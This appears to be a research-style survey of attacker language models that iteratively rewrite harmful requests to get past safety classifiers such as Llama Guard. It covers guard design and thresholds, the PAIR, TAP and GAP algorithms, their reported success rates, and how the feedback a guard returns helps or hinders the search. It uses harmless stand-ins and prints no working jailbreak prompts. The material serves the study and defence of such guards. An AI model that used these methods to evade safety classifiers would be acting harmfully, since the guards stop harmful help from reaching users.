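# Attacker language models that rewrite requests against a safety classifier's verdict

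## Guards, attacker models and the kinds of study

A guard is a classifier that labels messages to and from a chat model as safe or unsafe. Companies that deploy a chat model run a guard beside it and withhold whatever the guard flags, because the chat model's own training to refuse harmful requests sometimes fails. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes such classifiers as one layer of a defence that also includes the chat model's safety training. A person whose request the guard has blocked can reword it and try again, or have a language model reword it. When that model uses the results of earlier versions to write each new one, the procedure is a refinement loop. How well the loop works depends a good deal on what the guard reads and what it returns.

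### What a guard takes in and what it returns

Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which Meta released in December 2023, is the usual example. Meta built it by fine-tuning a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters on part of a set of 13,997 prompts with their responses, which Meta's red team had labelled. The guard's input has four parts: a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to classify either the user's or the assistant's message, the conversation, and the format for the answer. The guard first outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and if the message is unsafe, it lists the violated categories on a second line. The verdict is only the safe or unsafe label, with no measure of confidence.

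The user's message and the assistant's message need separate verdicts because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo.

A guard can therefore sit in several places. Let $x$ be the prompt and $M(x)$ the reply from the target model, the chat model under protection. An input guard classifies $x$ before the target model replies, an output guard classifies $M(x)$, and a transcript guard classifies the pair $[x, M(x)]$. Everyday usage is looser. In *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the documentation for Llama Guard 4, Meta tells developers to leave out the response when they check a prompt, and to include both messages when they check a response, since the prompt supplies context. A company that uses Llama Guard 4 for what Meta calls output filtering is thus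 running a transcript guard.

The guard's placement matters to both the operator and the attacker. According to *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, Meta's model card for the same guard, input filtering stops unsafe content early, while output filtering gives the target model a chance to answer an unsafe prompt safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the refusal rate more. An input guard checks only the prompt's wording. An output or transcript guard also checks the answer, which must contain the forbidden content for the attack to succeed, however innocent the prompt looks.

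The guard's input also includes the list of categories. *SingGuard* (2026) writes the task as a function $f_\theta(x, P) \to (y, z, c)$, where $x$ is the content, $P$ is the policy that the operator supplies, $y$ is the verdict, $z$ is an optional chain of reasoning and $c$ is the rule that the content breaks. The guard may correctly label content as safe if $P$ does not cover its risk. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to behave the same way by removing the violated category from the list in some training examples and changing the label to "safe". So a harmful prompt that passes is an evasion only if it fooled the guard, not if it fell outside the policy the guard was applying.

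As of 2026, companies can choose from many open guards. The baselines in *NExT-Guard* (2026) are Llama Guard 3 and 4, Google's ShieldGemma, NVIDIA's NemoGuard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2. *TRACE* (2026) adds PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, and Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, which can apply user-defined risk categories. IBM has its Granite Guardian models. The guards' outputs differ. WildGuard also reports whether a response is a refusal, and Qwen3Guard gives its results as risk levels (Qwen, 2025). To compare guards, researchers have to reduce these outputs to two labels, as *NExT-Guard* does.

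Several newer guards take the policy as free text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters, reasons from a policy that the developer writes. Mistral's Shieldstral, released in August 2026, has only three billion parameters. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) frames moderation as a yes-or-no question about the content. Some guards don't generate text. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a small encoder that classifies prompts and responses in a single pass, and lists robustness to harmful intent framed as roleplay as future work. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, in versions of 86 and 22 million parameters, looks for signs of a jailbreak or an injected instruction rather than judging whether the content is harmful.

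### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Behind most verdicts lies a number. In Llama Guard it is the probability of the first output token. Shieldstral's works in much the same way, as Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* explains: the guard produces a raw value $z$ for each of the words "yes" and "no", and the score is

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}},$$

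which lies between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the guard flags everything that scores at or above it.

A harmless stand-in policy shows what follows from that choice. Suppose an online bookshop runs a chat assistant and forbids it to reveal the endings of detective novels. The shop tests its guard on 1,000 prompts, of which 100 ask for an ending and 900 ask for something else. (The numbers are invented.)

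| Threshold | Requests for an ending flagged, of 100 | Detection rate | Other prompts flagged, of 900 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92 | 92% | 135 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 80% | 45 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 55 | 55% | 9 | 1% |

The detection rate is the share of forbidden prompts that the guard flags, and the false positive rate is the share of permitted prompts that it flags. The guard is the same in every row. Lowering the threshold makes it flag more requests for endings, but also more permitted prompts, which annoys more customers.

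The guard blocks many legitimate requests because forbidden ones are rare in ordinary traffic. If ten customers in 10,000 make the forbidden request for an ending, the guard at a threshold of 0.5 catches eight of them and also blocks about 500 people who wanted something else. An operator who learns of a successful attack therefore cannot simply lower the threshold, because that would block even more legitimate requests.

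Real operating points are often worse than the one in the bookshop example. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4, when checking responses in English, has a detection rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 11%, averaged over 13 categories of Meta's own test set. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that older Llama Guard models passed 97–99% of harmless prompts but flagged only 4.5–21.8% of harmful ones. The versions differ, and Young tested prompts while Meta tested responses. Labels probably explain part of the gap too. Of the 935 prompts that Young counted as harmful, 700 came from two collections of jailbreaks, and Llama Guard's categories cover harmful content but not jailbreak attempts as such. A detection rate depends on the guard, the threshold and the test set, so it means little unless all three are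 reported.

Some common measures do not depend on a single threshold. Inan and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, where recall is the detection rate and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The area summarises performance over all thresholds, so it measures how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones. Llama Guard reached 0.945 on prompts from its own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a public set of real conversations. A guard that ranks items well can still have a poorly chosen threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a rival guard, reports that Qwen3Guard had the best average area of the guards compared but trailed on two prompt benchmarks in F1, which combines precision and recall at one fixed threshold.

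Vendors also tend to advertise F1 scores. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* gives the averages from Mistral's own paper: 84.9% on text for both Shieldstral and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, 84.0% for Qwen3Guard and 69.1% for Llama Guard 4. These results come from fixed collections of text, with nobody rewriting the prompts in response to the guard.

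An attacker that rewrites requests chooses which prompts the guard receives, so it matters whether the attacker sees the guard's scores or only its verdicts. Suppose a request for an ending scores 0.95 and a rewrite of it scores 0.60. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard labels both "unsafe". An attacker that sees the scores can tell that the rewrite came much closer to passing, while one that sees only the verdicts learns just that it failed. Studies of refinement loops differ in which kind of access they give the attacker, and a loop's success with scores is weak evidence that it would work with verdicts alone.

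Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, used the trade-off between the two errors to measure how badly an attack weakens a guard. They set the threshold just low enough to flag every response in the attack that people had confirmed as harmful. Then they measured the share of requests from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, that the guard would refuse at that setting, and counted the guard as breached if the share exceeded 5%. The measure is strict, since a single harmful response with a score near zero is enough to push the refusal rate towards 100%. But operators can use it to see how many ordinary requests the guard would have to refuse to stop the attack.

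### Passing the guard and getting the help

Studies of refinement loops involve four roles. The attacker model writes and revises the candidate prompts. The target model answers them, and the guard labels the prompt, the answer or both. The judge, which may be a model or a person, decides whether an answer gives the harmful help originally requested.

Wang and colleagues explain that the guard cannot also serve as the judge, because it would block every answer that it would have graded as harmful, making the defence perfect by construction. They therefore used human judges. Under their rubric, a response counted only if it added specific and usable detail that the prompt did not contain.

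When a study uses a separate judge, each attempt has two results to record, the guard's verdict and the judge's, and they can differ. The table assumes that the guard checks the response.

| | Judge: the response gives the help first asked for | Judge: it does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard: safe** | The attack succeeds. | The prompt gets past the guard and the attacker gains nothing. |
| **Guard: unsafe** | The guard withholds a response that would have done harm. | The guard blocks a response that would have done none. |

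With an input guard the lower row is partly hypothetical, because the target model never answers a prompt that the guard has flagged.

The top right cell causes most of the trouble in reading this literature. An attempt can land there because the target model refused, because its answer was too vague to be useful, or because the rewrite no longer asks for the same thing. In the bookshop example, an attacker model that starts from "who is the murderer in this novel?" may arrive after several rounds at a question about how crime writers plan their plots. The guard correctly labels that question safe, but a study that counts every safe verdict as an evasion will count it too. An off-topic check, which tests whether a rewrite still asks for what the original asked for, removes such cases. It doesn't remove the refusals or the vague answers, so it cannot replace the judge.

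The bottom left cell matters to people who build guards. If a target model often complies with harmful requests but a guard catches the output, the system looks from outside much like one whose target model never complies. The operator needs to know which system it has, because the first depends entirely on the guard for safety.

Studies usually summarize an attack by the attack success rate, the share of original requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, under a stated judge and number of attempts. If success means landing in the top left cell, the rate measures harm that got through. Some studies count any safe verdict as a success, which alone can make their rates much higher.

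### Five designs and what each can show

The evidence on rewriting against guards comes from studies of quite different construction.

| Design | Role of the guard | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|
| Guard inside the attacked system | The attacker model receives the system's reaction, including blocks, after each attempt. | Whether a loop can get help out of this guard and this target model together. |
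| Verdict as the stopping rule | The search continues until the guard's verdict is "safe". | Whether passing prompts exist within reach of the search. |
| Attacker trained on the outcome | The guard's reaction feeds into a reward that changes the attacker model's weights. | Whether evasion is a skill that carries over to new requests. |
| Test on finished prompts | The guard labels prompts after the search has ended. | Which kinds of prompt the guard misses. |
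| Report on a deployed system | The guard works with other defences against real users or invited testers. | How the whole defence held up in use. |

A study has the guard in the loop when the guard's reaction reaches the attacker model during the search. The first design in the table always meets this description, but a stopping rule may not. Wang and colleagues took PAIR, a standard refinement loop, and ran it until the guard under test labelled an exchange safe while a second classifier of their own labelled it unsafe. They acknowledged that the method overlooks harmful answers that both classifiers label safe. A loop that stops at the first safe verdict can also succeed just by making enough attempts. The bookshop's guard, for example, misses 20% of requests for an ending at a threshold of 0.5. If every rewrite had an independent 20% chance of passing, ten attempts would produce at least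 one pass with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, even if the attacker model learned nothing from the guard. Rewrites of one request are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. To show that the guard's reaction helps the attacker, a study needs a comparison with the same number of attempts made without access to that reaction.

A trained attacker model may need only a few attempts on each new request, but training it takes a very large number of calls to the guard. Training an attacker is the natural way to test whether guards have regular weaknesses that a model can learn, though the results apply primarily to the guard that supplied the reward.

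Young's study tested guards on finished prompts. It ran 1,445 prompts once through each of ten open guards, with no target model and nobody revising the wording. This takes few resources and gives every guard the same material, whereas a loop writes different prompts for each guard. Because public prompts may have been in a guard's training data, Young added 145 new ones, but with so few the margin of error is about eight percentage points. A test of this kind probably overstates how well a guard performs, since an attacker who can adapt may find gaps that a fixed collection misses. It also records only whether a prompt passes, not whether a target model would have given any help.

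Reports on deployed systems come closest to the situation operators care about, because they cover real traffic and people with their own reasons to persist. However, the reasons attacks fail are hardest to determine from these reports. The guard may have stopped the attack, the target model may have refused, or the company may have closed the account. Outsiders can tell how often each happened only if the company publishes the counts.

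## How the refinement loop works

Many refinement loops build on two algorithms from late 2023, PAIR and TAP. Both mainly target the safety training of chat models, and most of their tests included no guard. In both algorithms, a judge model grades each answer from 1 to 10, and the attacker model sees the grade. An attacker who faces a guard may see only its verdict.

### PAIR: one chain of attempts

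*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a method designed for an attacker who can send text to the target model and read its replies but cannot access its internals. Each round has four steps.

1. **Propose.** The attacker model, whose standing instructions contain the original request, writes a candidate prompt.
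2. **Query.** The target model answers the prompt. It sees nothing of the earlier attempts.
3. **Score.** The judge, in this case GPT-4, rates the answer. A refusal or an irrelevant answer gets 1, and a full, detailed answer to the original request gets 10. Only a 10 counts as success.
4. **Revise.** After any lower score, the prompt, the answer and the score go into the attacker model's conversation history, and the attacker model writes the next candidate.

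In symbols, let $C_{t-1}$ be the history before round $t$. The attacker model $A$, the target model $M$ and the judge $J$ then produce

$$P_t \sim A(C_{t-1}), \qquad R_t \sim M(P_t), \qquad S_t = J(P_t, R_t), \qquad C_t = C_{t-1} + (P_t, R_t, S_t).$$

Everything the attacker model learns about this particular target reaches it through $R_t$ and $S_t$.

Before each new prompt, the attacker model also writes a few sentences on how the last answer fell short and what to change. When Chao and colleagues dropped that step, the success rate against Google's PaLM-2 fell from 72% to 56%. When they instead dropped the example prompts from the attacker's instructions, the success rate fell only to 70%, but the average number of queries per success rose from 14.6 to 21.3.

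Chao and colleagues call one such conversation a stream. They ran 20 streams for each request, with at most three rounds per stream, so a request could use up to 60 queries to the target model. They kept the streams short because, in tests on GPT-3.5, most successes came on the first or second query and further rounds added fewer and fewer. Beyond 50 rounds the results got worse, possibly because the attacker model had started to repeat itself.

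The first prompt in each stream uses no feedback from the target. If a good share of the successes come from these first prompts, they are better explained by a capable attacker model making 20 first attempts than by the loop learning from the target. Two rounds were the most efficient depth, so one revision seems worthwhile, but the evidence for long chains of revision is much weaker.

In their main test, Chao and colleagues ran PAIR on 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests with many near-duplicates. The attacker model was Vicuna-13B, an open model with few safeguards. PAIR succeeded on 100% of the requests against Vicuna, 72% against PaLM-2, 62% against GPT-4 and 60% against GPT-3.5, but only 10% against Llama 2 and 6% against each of two early Claude models. Successful attacks took between 12 and 34 queries on average, depending on the target. The best-known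 earlier method, which uses a model's gradients to search for strings of tokens, was allowed 256,000 queries per request.

Replacing Vicuna with GPT-3.5, a generally stronger model, as the attacker lowered the success rate against PaLM-2 from 72% to 58%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered, and that Vicuna followed the instructions and output format more reliably.

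### TAP: branches and two rounds of pruning

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, found two sources of waste in PAIR. All the streams start from the same history, so their first prompts tend to be similar, and most of the attacker model's prompts drifted away from the original request. The paper's algorithm, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), replaces the separate streams with a tree and discards bad candidates at two points.

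Three numbers set the size of the tree. The branching factor $b$ is the number of revisions the attacker model writes for each surviving prompt. The width $w$ is the maximum number of prompts that survive a round, and the depth $d$ is the maximum number of rounds.

In each round, the attacker model writes $b$ revisions of every surviving prompt, with the history of that prompt's branch in its context. An evaluator model, again GPT-4, then checks the revisions and deletes any that are off-topic. The target model answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10. The search ends if any answer scores 10. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps the $w$ highest-scoring prompts, breaking ties arbitrarily, and starts the next round. A single PAIR stream is the special case with $b = 1$ and no pruning.

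Mehrotra and colleagues set $b = 4$, $w = 10$ and $d = 10$. The most queries that one run can send to the target model follows from counting the prompts that enter each round. One prompt, the original request, enters the first round and produces 4 revisions. All 4 survive, since the width allows 10, and they produce 16 revisions in the second round. From then on the width binds: 10 prompts enter each round and produce 40 revisions. Over ten rounds,

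$$\sum_{t=1}^{10} 4 \cdot \min(4^{\,t-1}, 10) = 4 + 16 + 8 \times 40 = 340.$$

The sum as Mehrotra and colleagues print it has one more term and gives 380, and they also give a simpler upper bound, $w \times b \times d = 400$. Real runs use far fewer queries than any of these figures, averaging under 30 against most targets, because the search stops at the first success and the off-topic check removes many revisions before the target model sees them. The check doesn't reduce calls to the attacker model, which still has to write the off-topic revisions, or to the evaluator, which still has to read them, so a fair comparison of budgets has to count those calls too.

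The tree did better than the chains against nearly every target on the same 50 AdvBench requests. Mehrotra and colleagues graded the results twice, once with GPT-4 and once by hand, without knowing which method had produced each answer.

| Target model | TAP, GPT-4 as judge | PAIR, GPT-4 as judge | TAP, human judges | PAIR, human judges | Mean queries, TAP / PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 60% | 74% | 60% | 28.8 / 39.6 |
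| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 44% | 76% | 58% | 22.5 / 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 78% | 88% | 62% | 16.2 / 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 24% | 42% | 22% | 116.2 / 55.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 66.4 / 60.0 |

The human grades are safer to rely on because GPT-4 both steered the search and graded its outcome, so the search could exploit GPT-4's mistakes as a judge. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP leads PAIR by 40 percentage points under GPT-4's grades and by 18 under the human grades. The two sets of grades are also partly inconsistent. Mehrotra and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 wrongly declared success in 13% of cases and never missed a real success, yet the human judges found more PAIR successes on GPT-4 Turbo than GPT-4 did.

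Mehrotra and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm one at a time to find out which made it effective. They targeted GPT-4 Turbo, then the strongest commercial model, so the figures are now of historical interest, but few later studies separate the effects of a loop's parts this clearly.

| Version of TAP | Attack success rate | Mean queries to the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84% | 22.5 |
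| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| Without the off-topic check | 72% | 55.4 |

The large drop in success without branching is little evidence of how a tree compares with chains that get the same chance to revise, because the experiment compared a tree with many very short chains. To make up for the smaller number of queries, Mehrotra and colleagues ran the unbranched version 40 times on each request and counted the request as a success if any run succeeded. An unbranched chain ends as soon as the off-topic check deletes its only candidate, and many must have ended early. If the average of 33.1 queries covers all 40 repetitions, the 52% of requests that failed used at most about 64 queries each, or 1.6 per chain.

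Without the off-topic check, the search needed more than twice as many queries and still succeeded less often. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute this to the limit on width, since off-topic prompts can fill all ten places in a bad round and push out every on-topic prompt. Even after the attacker model saw an off-topic prompt fail, up to half of the prompts that followed were also off-topic, a significantly higher share than after an on-topic prompt.

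The wording of the attacker's instructions seems to matter less than the structure of the search. A version of TAP with much simpler instructions and no examples still succeeded on 82% of requests, using an average of 35 queries.

### GAP: memory shared between branches

In TAP, each branch uses only its own history, so if one branch finds a kind of rewrite that nearly works, the others can't use it. *Graph of Attacks with Pruning* (Schwartz, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) introduced GAP, an algorithm that collects the histories of all branches, sorts them by their best scores, and shows the attacker model the top ten whenever it writes a new prompt. GAP also keeps these histories from one request to the next, so later searches can draw on whatever worked for earlier requests.

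Against GPT-3.5, GAP succeeded on 96% of the 50 AdvBench requests with 10.4 queries per success, while TAP succeeded on 78% with 26.3. These runs differed in attacker model as well as algorithm, since GAP used a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters and TAP used Vicuna-13B. When Schwartz and colleagues ran GAP with Vicuna-13B, it succeeded on 92% with 14.2 queries. The algorithm therefore accounts for 14 of the 18 percentage points and about three quarters of the saving in queries. On another target, Qwen2.5-7B, TAP and GAP with the same attacker model both reached 96%, but GAP used 11.6 queries to TAP's 16.4.

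Part of GAP's advantage is available only to an attacker with many requests. Someone with a single request would benefit from sharing between branches but not from sharing between requests, and the comparison with TAP does not separate the two effects. The memory also makes the 50 results depend on one another and on the order of the requests, so they are weaker evidence than 50 independent trials. None of this is a drawback for a company testing its own system on a long list of requests. Schwartz and colleagues had that use in mind, and they also tested the finished prompts on several guards and retrained one of the guards on them.

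### How the loops fare on newer models

Chat models have become much harder to jailbreak, though unevenly. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested PAIR and TAP on 100 AdvBench requests, with ten queries per request and an open Mixtral model as the attacker. PAIR succeeded on 2% of requests against Claude Haiku 5.5, 22% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 39% against the older GPT-4.1 mini. TAP succeeded on 15%, 62% and 67%, respectively. With Mehrotra and colleagues' settings, a TAP run can send 20 queries before it has to drop any prompts for low scores. If Tan and colleagues used similar settings, TAP's lead at ten queries came from branching and the off-topic check, since ranking had hardly begun.

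The rates are lower still for Anthropic's larger models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), TAP succeeded in 8.52% of 7,826 cases against Claude Opus 4.8, 5.02% against Claude Fable 5 and 8.75% against Claude Fable 5.1. TAP can also be compared with persuasive rewrites that the attackers sent once, with no feedback or search.

| Target model | One persuasive rewrite | TAP |
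|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 8.52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.42% | 5.02% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 8.75% |

TAP's search multiplied the success rate by twelve against Fable 5 and added about one percentage point against Fable 5.1. The two attacks differ in more than feedback, so the gap between their success rates doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. But the small gap on Fable 5.1 does show that refinement may contribute very little to a loop's high success rate. A tester who reports only TAP's 8.75% on that model would miss that an attack that uses far fewer resources does almost as well.

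### What changes when a verdict replaces the score

TAP uses the score to decide when to stop and which branches to keep, and to give the attacker model feedback on its last attempt. If an input guard in front of the target model returns only "safe" or "unsafe", deciding when to stop is no harder, provided that a separate judge still reads the answers to the prompts that pass. However, the guard's verdict is less useful than the score for choosing branches and giving feedback.

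TAP can't rank blocked prompts against each other because they all get the same score. If the guard blocks all 16 revisions in the second round, TAP keeps an arbitrary ten, so a rewrite that almost passed is as likely to be kept as one that just repeats the request.

The attacker model also has less to read. A ten-point score can convey at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information and a verdict at most one. When verdicts are lopsided they convey much less. If the guard passes a share $q$ of the rewrites, an average verdict carries

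$$H(q) = -q \log_2 q - (1-q) \log_2 (1-q)$$

bits, which for $q = 0.05$ is about 0.29. (Judge scores fall short of their maximum as well, since every plain refusal gets a 1.) A block also withholds the target model's answer. In PAIR and TAP the attacker model can at least read a refusal, which may mention what the target objected to.

If the attacker model sees only verdicts, it can learn only by comparing text that passed with text that the guard blocked, so it can't start learning until something passes. At a pass rate of 5%, the first pass would take 20 attempts on average if attempts were independent. Once a rewrite has passed, the attacker model can compare it with the most similar rewrite that failed and guess which difference mattered. The guess is much more reliable when the two texts differ in one respect than when they differ in ten.

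A small tree shows how these effects play out. Suppose that a company forbids its assistant to give cake recipes and enforces the rule with an input guard that blocks every prompt with a score of 0.5 or more. The original request is "Give me a recipe for chocolate cake." The attacker uses a tree with $b = 3$, $w = 1$ and $d = 2$, so that the attacker model writes three revisions and only one survives into the second round. (The scores are invented.)

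| Revision in the first round | Still asks for the recipe? | Guard's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "How do I bake a chocolate cake?" | Yes | 0.97 | Unsafe |
| B. "What do I do, in order, with flour, cocoa, eggs and a round tin?" | Yes | 0.62 | Unsafe |
| C. "Who baked the first chocolate cake?" | No | 0.04 | Safe |

The off-topic check removes C before it reaches the guard, which then blocks both A and B. An attacker who can see the scores keeps B, because it came much closer to passing. An attacker who sees only verdicts can't tell A and B apart and must pick one at random. Suppose that in the second round one revision of B passes and elicits a recipe, while no revision of A does. The search with scores then succeeds, while the search with only verdicts succeeds half the time. Keeping a wider tree can partly make up for the lack of scores. With a width of 2, the tie would be harmless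 because A and B would both survive, but the second round would take up to six queries instead of three.

Without the off-topic check, a loop that stops at the first safe verdict ends with C, which passes the guard but doesn't produce a recipe, as in the bookshop example. If the loop instead continues until a judge sees a recipe, the algorithm keeps C and discards A and B, because C has a better mark than either of them. In the second round, the attacker model writes three more questions about the history of cake, the guard passes them all, and the search ends without a recipe. Using the guard's scores would not have prevented this, because C has the lowest score in the table.

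An off-topic prompt does less harm in the original TAP. The evaluator compares the answer with the original request, so an answer about the first baker of chocolate cake gets a 1, the same as a refusal. C would therefore tie with A and B, whereas it beats them when the guard's verdict sets the ranking. TAP lost 12 percentage points without its off-topic check, and a loop that ranks its candidates by a guard's verdict would probably lose more without such a check.

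Like many guards, the check is a language model reading a rewrite, so a disguise that hides the request from a guard may also hide it from the check. Revision B never mentions cake, so a strict check might delete it as off-topic even though it is the most promising of the three. *CoP* (2025) uses a softer version, in which the judge model rates both how far each rewrite succeeded and how close it stays to the original request. A graded rating lets a loop tolerate some distance from the original wording, but someone still has to choose how much distance to allow.

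### Tests with coarser and finer feedback

In an appendix, Mehrotra and colleagues report testing TAP with a yes-or-no evaluator. GPT-4 still judged the answers, but it gave a binary mark instead of a score from 1 to 10. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate went from 84% to 86% and the average number of queries from 22.5 to 23.4. The success rates differ by only one request out of 50, so the binary mark appears to have made no real difference.

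The test suggests that the fineness of the scoring scale matters little when the loop has other sources of feedback, but it doesn't show that a guard's verdict is as good as a score. Ranking played little part in these runs. The tree drops candidates for low scores only when more than ten remain after a round, which cannot happen until the second round is over and up to 20 queries have been sent. The average was 22.5 queries, including failed searches, which use many queries, so most successful searches had probably ended by then. The binary evaluator also had the original request and the target model's full answer, the attacker model could read that answer too, and the off-topic check was still running. An attacker blocked by an input guard has only the off-topic check.

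In another experiment, Mehrotra and colleagues used Llama Guard as the judge. This comes closer to using a real guard's verdict, but with the meaning reversed, since a response labelled "unsafe" counted as a success for the attacker. This version had no off-topic check, because Llama Guard cannot perform one. Against GPT-4 Turbo, success fell to 26% and the average number of queries rose to 78.7. In a separate experiment, they ran TAP against target models that Llama Guard was protecting.

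The missing off-topic check can explain only part of that fall, since TAP with GPT-4 as evaluator and no check still reached 72%. The binary format is an unlikely cause, given the result with GPT-4's binary marks, so the content of the verdict probably explains the rest. Llama Guard received the response without any prompt and labelled it by its own categories, so its verdict did not depend on whether the response answered the original request. The high number of queries suggests that it often failed to flag successful responses, so the search continued. GPT-3.5 made the opposite error in the same role. It marked responses as successful too early, so searches stopped after 4.4 queries on average and only 4% of them had succeeded.

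Tan and colleagues went the other way and gave the attacker model more feedback than a single score. They argue that an overall score says too little about what is wrong with an answer. Their evaluator, a model called Jev, estimates the probability that an answer complies, refuses, changes the subject, merely repeats the request, or takes one of three other stances. It also rates how specific, complete and relevant the answer is. The score that guides the search is

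$$m = P_{\text{engage}} \cdot S,$$

where $P_{\text{engage}}$ is the probability that the answer complies at least in part and $S$ is its specificity, both between 0 and 1. An answer that agrees cheerfully and says nothing useful gets a low $m$.

If an answer engages with the request and improves on the branch's best score, the next revision targets specificity or completeness, whichever is weaker. In the cake example, a reply with exact quantities but no baking time would lead to a revision aimed at completeness. If the answer doesn't engage or doesn't improve, the branch switches to another kind of rewrite. A branch that has tried every kind restarts from the best state any branch has found, which resembles GAP's shared memory.

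With ten queries, this loop succeeded on an average of 84.4% of AdvBench requests across five open models, against 72.6% for TAP. Its lead over TAP was four percentage points on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and eleven on GPT-4.1 mini. The gains on the harder targets are modest, and some of them may come from switching and restarting, which TAP does not do, rather than from the richer feedback. The diagnosis also depends on having an answer to read. When a guard withholds the answer, the evaluator has nothing to grade, and the attacker model's only feedback is that the request was blocked.

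## Experiments with the guard in the loop

Mehrotra and colleagues tested whether a refinement loop still works when a guard withholds harmful answers. They placed the original Llama Guard behind nine target models to classify each prompt together with its answer. The attacker model received the answer if the guard labelled the pair safe, and a fixed one-sentence refusal otherwise.

The attacker model therefore couldn't distinguish a block by the guard from a refusal by the target model, although the two call for different rewrites. After a refusal, the attacker has to get the target model to answer, but after a block by a guard that reads the answer, it has to change what the answer looks like. An attacker model that treats every block as a refusal may keep trying to get an answer from a target model that has already complied.

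### TAP and PAIR against models protected by Llama Guard

The other settings matched those in the unguarded tests, with 50 AdvBench requests, Vicuna-13B as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives TAP's success rate and its mean number of queries to the target model.

| Target model | Success, no guard | Queries, no guard | Success, Llama Guard | Queries, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
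| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 100% | 13.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 23.1 | 84% | 23.0 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 84% | 27.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 80% | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 96% | 50.0 |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 16.2 | 78% | 28.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 90% | 15.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 44% | 107.9 |

Across the nine models, the guard lowered TAP's average success rate from 78% to 73% and raised its average number of queries from 35 to 40. Each request changes a model's success rate by two percentage points, so small differences mean little. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on three fewer requests with the guard, and on three other models it did slightly better with the guard than without it. The drop on PaLM-2, from 49 successes to 39, is too large to attribute to chance.

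With the guard, the attacker needed more queries to succeed against GPT-4o, while against PaLM-2 it mainly failed more often. Only two of the 50 guarded searches against GPT-4o failed. Even if both had run to TAP's limit of 340 queries, the 48 successful ones would have averaged about 38 queries, compared with at most 17 without the guard. Against PaLM-2, 11 searches failed with the guard and one without it. Failed searches usually end far below the limit, presumably because the off-topic check deletes so many revisions. Every search against guarded Llama 2 failed, after an average of 60 queries. If failed searches against PaLM-2 used about as many, successful ones took roughly 19 queries with the guard and 15 without it.

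The two patterns can arise from guards with the same detection rate. Suppose that an assistant must not give cake recipes, that half of the attacker's requests are for chocolate cake and half for lemon cake, and that each attempt has a 20% chance of eliciting a recipe. Guard A blocks a random half of all recipes, while guard B blocks every chocolate recipe and no lemon ones, so both have a detection rate of 50%. An attacker with 50 independent attempts per request gets past guard A on 99.5% of requests, since $1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 0.995$, but needs ten attempts on average instead of the five it would need without a guard. Against guard B, the attacker gets almost every lemon recipe, as quickly as it would without a guard, but never gets a chocolate one.

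A guard with scattered misses slows the loop, while one that reliably recognises some kinds of content stops it on those kinds. Llama Guard's effect resembled guard A's on GPT-4o and was closer to guard B's on PaLM-2. GPT-4o may have varied its answers more from one prompt to the next, but the published figures don't show whether it did. An operator can't distinguish guards A and B by a detection rate measured on finished prompts.

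PAIR's results with the guard are harder to interpret. A failed PAIR search should use its whole budget of 60 queries. On guarded Llama 2, 96% of the searches failed, so the average should have been at least 57 queries, but Mehrotra and colleagues report 15.7. The averages they report for five other targets are also too low. Those runs must have had a smaller budget or a different way of counting queries, and their lower success rates (for example, 22% on GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 44% without the guard) may partly reflect fewer attempts.

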